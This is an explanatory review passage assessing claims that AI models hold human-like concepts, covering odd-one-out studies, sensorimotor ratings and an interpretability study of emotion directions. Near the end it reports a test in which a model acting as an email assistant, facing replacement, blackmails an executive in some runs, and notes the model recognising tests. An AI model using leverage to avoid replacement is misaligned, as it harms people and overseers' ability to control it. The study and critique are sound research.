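Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing one explanation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that could implement one could also implement the other. This lets a researcher ask whether two models work the same way without first describing how either works.

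The test starts by making variants of each model, altering components that don't contribute to the task. It then checks whether each variant's activity is closer to its own original's than to the other model's. If the two models share an interpretation, variants should be closer to their own originals about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If they are always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-built six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same solution scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. On the sentences about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between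 the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that identified the circuits in both families.

This use of representational similarity is better than a single score because it shows how much similarity to expect between two networks that work in the same way. But the researcher must already know which components are safe to alter, and for the language models that knowledge came from those earlier studies. The comparison also uses linear similarity, so it could still miss faint features. The main obstacle to using this method for claims about human concepts is that nobody can make a hundred variants of a person's brain that think in the same way.

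### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues point out that the same situation arises in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it helps people predict and control the network, even if other explanations would work as well. Méloux and colleagues think this view resolves much of the dispute over illusions. Wu and colleagues want explanations that help people predict and control a network, and a direction can serve that purpose even if the network's own signal follows a different path.

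This is a fair standard for many purposes, but anyone applying it has to specify which predictions and what control they mean. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is nearly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to a layer's weights. Such an edit can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it can work even in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. But other researchers have found that the edited model often doesn't adjust related facts to match. The edit is good enough for someone who needs only that one answer changed. But a person who came to believe that the tower had moved would also give different directions to it, and a claim that the network has the person's concept implies that the network would too.

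## Assessing a published claim of human-like concepts

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two AI models millions of times which of three objects was the odd one out, and the models' choices resembled people's. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, the researchers took this as evidence that the models had formed human-like concepts of objects. The study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, suits a worked assessment because its data are extensive, its methods are clear, and its title makes a claim about representations.

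### From choices to dimensions

The study used the THINGS odd-one-out data set, on which Avitan and Golan based their simulations. It includes 4.7 million groups of three objects, drawn from a pool of 1,854 and judged by 12,340 people. Du and colleagues gave the same groups to two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model, received photographs of the objects. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition.

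The team then looked for a short list of scores for each object, one per dimension, that would predict the choices. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores on each dimension. The team converted these similarities into the probability of each choice using the same formula as Avitan and Golan, with a temperature of 1.

The fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. It allows no negative scores and penalises large ones, so most end up near zero. Suppose an almond and a walnut each score 2 on one dimension, a satellite scores 0 on it, and all three score 0 on the rest. The satellite is then the odd one out with probability 0.96, and a researcher who saw which objects scored highest might call the dimension "food".

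Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for the two models and for people. Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model because earlier researchers had settled on 66 for people, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given how consistent the choices are | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
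| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |

The first row shows how well each system's dimensions predict that system's own choices, so the 63.4% does not measure Gemini's agreement with people.

The evidence for a human-like arrangement comes from comparing the models' dimensions with people's. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human one, as did 31 of ChatGPT's. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The models lacked the human dimensions for red things, white things and tubular things, and they tended to divide objects into narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear.

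Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations, "while not identical to human ones, share fundamental similarities" with them. They also report the differences, including cases where people chose by colour and ChatGPT chose by what an object is for.

### Which results use internal activity

The dimensions summarise choices, so any two systems that made the same choices would get the same dimensions, even if one were just a stored list of answers. Du and colleagues used this approach mainly because they had no access to the internal activity of ChatGPT or Gemini. They also point out that psychologists infer people's mental representations from behaviour. This is a fair defence of the comparison, since the 66 human dimensions also come from choices. But the comparison supports a claim about similar choices, and readers may take the title as a claim about what is inside the models.

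Some side analyses did use internal activity, from models whose internals researchers can inspect. The most informative one tested whether a model's choices reveal how its activity is arranged. For 48 objects, the team compared similarities based on choices with similarities based on activity. The two correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a language model, and at 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model.

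| Correlation with people's similarities | From the model's choices | From its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's choices were therefore much more human-like than the activity the team measured. That activity came from the last layer of the image-processing part, before the language part, so a later layer might have matched people better. Even so, these results don't justify using choices as a stand-in for activity. In another analysis, the fitted dimensions kept about 90% of the accuracy of the original features, but the team had generated those choices from the features themselves, so the result shows that the fitting compresses features well.

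The claim about internal arrangement would be much stronger if someone found a layer of an open model that matched people's similarity judgments about as well as the model's choices do, and then confirmed the match on new objects.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) makes a similar claim with more direct evidence, drawn from language models' internal activity. It reports that the representations these models form while inferring a concept from context predict people's judgements and align with brain activity. This match does not show whether the models use the representations as people do.

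E, Du and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier odd-one-out study, write in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* that it is still unclear whether multimodal models' internal representations align with human cognition. They trained newer Qwen models to explain their odd-one-out choices using the 66 human dimensions. The trained models predicted between 56% and 57% of people's choices on new sets of three, while the human dimensions predict 64%. The models' internal activity also became more similar to fMRI recordings, although the brain maps set every decrease to almost zero. Because the models were trained towards the human dimensions, this improvement does not show whether such representations emerge naturally.

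### The match with the brain

Du and colleagues also report a strong match with brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. The recordings came from four people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. ChatGPT and Gemini never judged these photographs. The team bridged the gap with CLIP, the image-and-caption model:

1. Extract CLIP's features for the 1,854 THINGS objects.
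2. Fit a regression that predicts each object's scores on the 66 dimensions from those features.
3. Use the regression to estimate scores for the photographs that people saw in the scanner.
4. Compare the estimated scores with the brain recordings.

A news report by Xinhua (2025) described the dimensions as strongly correlated with brain activity but left out this step. The step matters because every score in the comparison is a weighted sum of CLIP's features, and CLIP already predicts activity in visual cortex well. Gemini's choices still contributed something, since its dimensions matched the category-selective regions better than CLIP's own did. The result therefore shows that Gemini's choices can pick out brain-relevant information in CLIP, but it doesn't compare Gemini's own activity with brain activity.

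The size of the match also depends on the measure. ChatGPT's dimensions scored about 60% as high as the human dimensions, which went through the same CLIP step, on RSA and 90% as high on linear predictivity. Gemini's scored about 85% as high on RSA and nearly 100% as high on linear predictivity. As in other comparisons, linear predictivity, which involves more fitting, made the systems look more alike.

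These brain regions make the test easier to pass. A region that responds most strongly to faces will respond differently to a photograph of a crowd and one of an empty beach, and so will almost any system that distinguishes people from places. A useful baseline would be a handful of labels, such as "person", "building" and "food", put through the same four steps. If the labels scored about as well as Gemini's dimensions, the brain match would show only that Gemini represents broad categories.

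### Rivals, stimuli and chance

The study found that ChatGPT and Gemini matched people's similarity judgments better than models trained only on images or a simple filter that detects edges and stripes. So low-level image features don't explain the result.

Two other rivals are harder to rule out. The first is a program that chooses by category alone. It picks the vehicle when the other two objects are animals and guesses when all three categories differ. Its dimensions would be easy to name, and many would probably correlate with human ones. The second is a program that counts shared words, which is a rival for ChatGPT because ChatGPT was given definitions. If the definitions of "almond" and "walnut" both mention nuts, this program would put them together without representing what a nut is. If either program matched anything like 31 human dimensions, the count would be weak evidence for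 the richer claim.

Even if the analysis included every rival, it might not identify the right one. Avitan and Golan recovered the true model less than 80% of the time from choices about the same objects. They had fitted networks to human choices, which Du and colleagues did not do, so that rate doesn't apply to the dimension-matching method. That method needs its own recovery test.

The study's objects cover far more of everyday life than those in most experiments, which is a strength. But random sets of three rarely test fine distinctions. If a category contains a tenth of the objects, all three come from it in only about one trial in a thousand. Most trials compare things as different as an almond and a satellite, where broad categories are enough to make the choice. A set of three dogs, or a red tomato with a red car and a green pear, would test more of what people know. If the models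 still chose as people do in such trials, the rival explanation based on broad categories would be harder to defend.

Chance is a smaller concern. Two unrelated dimensions measured on 1,854 objects typically have a correlation of only about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.4 is well above chance even after searching 66 candidates for the best match. But 0.4 is a low threshold for calling two dimensions the same, because dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variance.

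The team also checked whether the fitting method creates meaningful dimensions by itself. They gave every object a random list of 1,000 numbers, generated choices from those lists, and got dimensions that nobody could interpret, so the method cannot be the only source of the meaning. But random lists contain no groups of similar objects, whereas an untrained network given definitions still produces similar activity for similar wording. Running Llama 3.1 with random weights would be a stricter control. If the resulting dimensions were also easy to name, the names would reflect the definitions more than anything the trained model had learned.

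The researchers did little to test the names they gave the dimensions. Ten of them labelled each dimension from its 12 highest-scoring images, and the lead researchers chose the final label. When they used a newer version of Gemini to name the same dimensions, its labels often matched theirs but were sometimes very different. For one dimension, it produced "obsolete technology" where the researchers had written "round/curvature-related". Du and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's weakness at abstraction. It would be better to test whether the label alone predicts how new objects score, as researchers do for autoencoder features.

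### Where agreement with people stops

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) show how much information a single score can leave out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on scales people had used in two earlier surveys. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of each part of the body.

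The team compared each model with individual people, using agreement between pairs of people as the benchmark. They also ran RSA separately for each of the three kinds of scale. The RSA figures below are averages over the two models from each company.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons where a model did not fall detectably short of the benchmark | RSA, OpenAI models | RSA, Google models |
|---|---|---|---|
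| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The models' ratings of how pleasant flowers are resembled people's much more than their ratings of how flowers smell or what one does with them. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, though. Only GPT-4 succeeded on any sensory or motor scales, six in all, and when judged by RSA, the OpenAI models did almost as well on the sensory scales as on the non-sensorimotor ones. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales related to vision. The two models differ in other ways too, so images may not fully explain that advantage. Xu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

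Now suppose a researcher pooled all 18 scales into one RSA score. The sensory and motor scales are shorter than some of the others, so their ratings vary less. Let each of the seven non-sensorimotor ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each of the other 11 a standard deviation of 1, and let all of them be independent and normally distributed. Imagine a model that matches people perfectly on the seven and is completely unrelated to them on the 11. With squared distances, each scale contributes in proportion to the fourth power of its standard deviation, so the expected correlation is

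$$\frac{7\times 2^4}{7\times 2^4+11\times 1^4}=\frac{112}{123}\approx 0.91$$

A score of 0.91 looks like near-complete agreement, even though the model has learned nothing about smell, touch or movement. If the researcher first gave every scale the same standard deviation, the score would fall to 7/18, or 0.39. Reporting a separate score for each kind of scale avoids this problem.

Xu and colleagues' results also come from the models' answers rather than their internal activity. The models at first replied that they had no body and could not rate such experiences, so the team asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore measure what a model can report about people. The advantage of ratings over odd-one-out choices is that the team could ask about each property directly.

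The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Du and colleagues also found the largest differences in perceptual properties, with dimensions for particular colours missing from both models. Neither an overall match between two sets of choices nor a list of the shared dimensions alone would have revealed this.

### Changing a concept inside a model

Du and colleagues told ChatGPT to focus on colour, and it then chose the object that people had chosen. They also deleted single dimensions from the fitted scores and recalculated the choices. Deleting "protective" left ChatGPT's predicted choice unchanged, but deleting "plant-related/green" changed Gemini's predicted choice from a downspout to limes. These deletions changed the researchers' summary but not the models, so they can't show which information the models use.

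A study from Anthropic shows what intervening on a model's activity can add. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without naming the emotion. The team averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral conversations. This left one direction for each emotion.

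They tested these directions on texts with nearly the same wording but different meanings. In one, a user reports taking a dose of a painkiller and feeling great. When they raised the dose in the text from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, which would not have happened if it only detected frightening words.

The model's arrangement of the emotions also resembled the human one. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the direction along which the model's representations varied most correlated at 0.81 with ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a "sanity check", because they expect much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar structure. A match of this kind is the main evidence in the odd-one-out study.

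Their main evidence comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It receives information that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The direction they added or subtracted was 5% of the typical size of the activity.

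| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A general disturbance can't easily explain this pattern, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. Nor can negative emotion in general, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. There is also some evidence that the model uses the "desperate" direction without steering, because blackmail was more frequent in versions of the scenario where that direction was already more active. However, only six versions were compared.

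The study therefore supports the claim that an internal representation of a concept affects what the model does, which the odd-one-out study cannot support. Its evidence that these effects are human-like is weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues judge them human-like because they fit our expectations of desperate people, but they did not compare them with measurements of how people behave. They also found differences from human emotion. A person's sadness usually lasts, while these directions track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same directions represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in brains.

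The same approach would work for objects in an open multimodal model. A researcher could find the direction for "animal", increase the activation along it while the model is shown a toy dog, a real dog and a toy car, and predict which odd-one-out choice should change. If the choice changed as predicted, the model also answered that the toy dog needs food, and its answers about colour stayed the same, this would support the claim of a human-like concept much more strongly than any number of further odd-one-out choices could.

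### Three wordings of the result

The checks leave the following wordings of Du and colleagues' result, from weakest to strongest:

1. "ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 chose the odd one out among everyday objects in ways that partly resemble people's choices, with less use of colour, shape and texture." The evidence supports this wording.
2. "Inside these models, activity is arranged so that objects stand in roughly the same relations as they do for people." The evidence doesn't support this wording, because nobody measured the activity of either model, and in the open models choices were an unreliable guide to activity.
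3. "These models have human concepts of objects." The evidence doesn't support this wording either. It would need everything the second wording needs, along with interventions showing that the models use the representations as people use their concepts.
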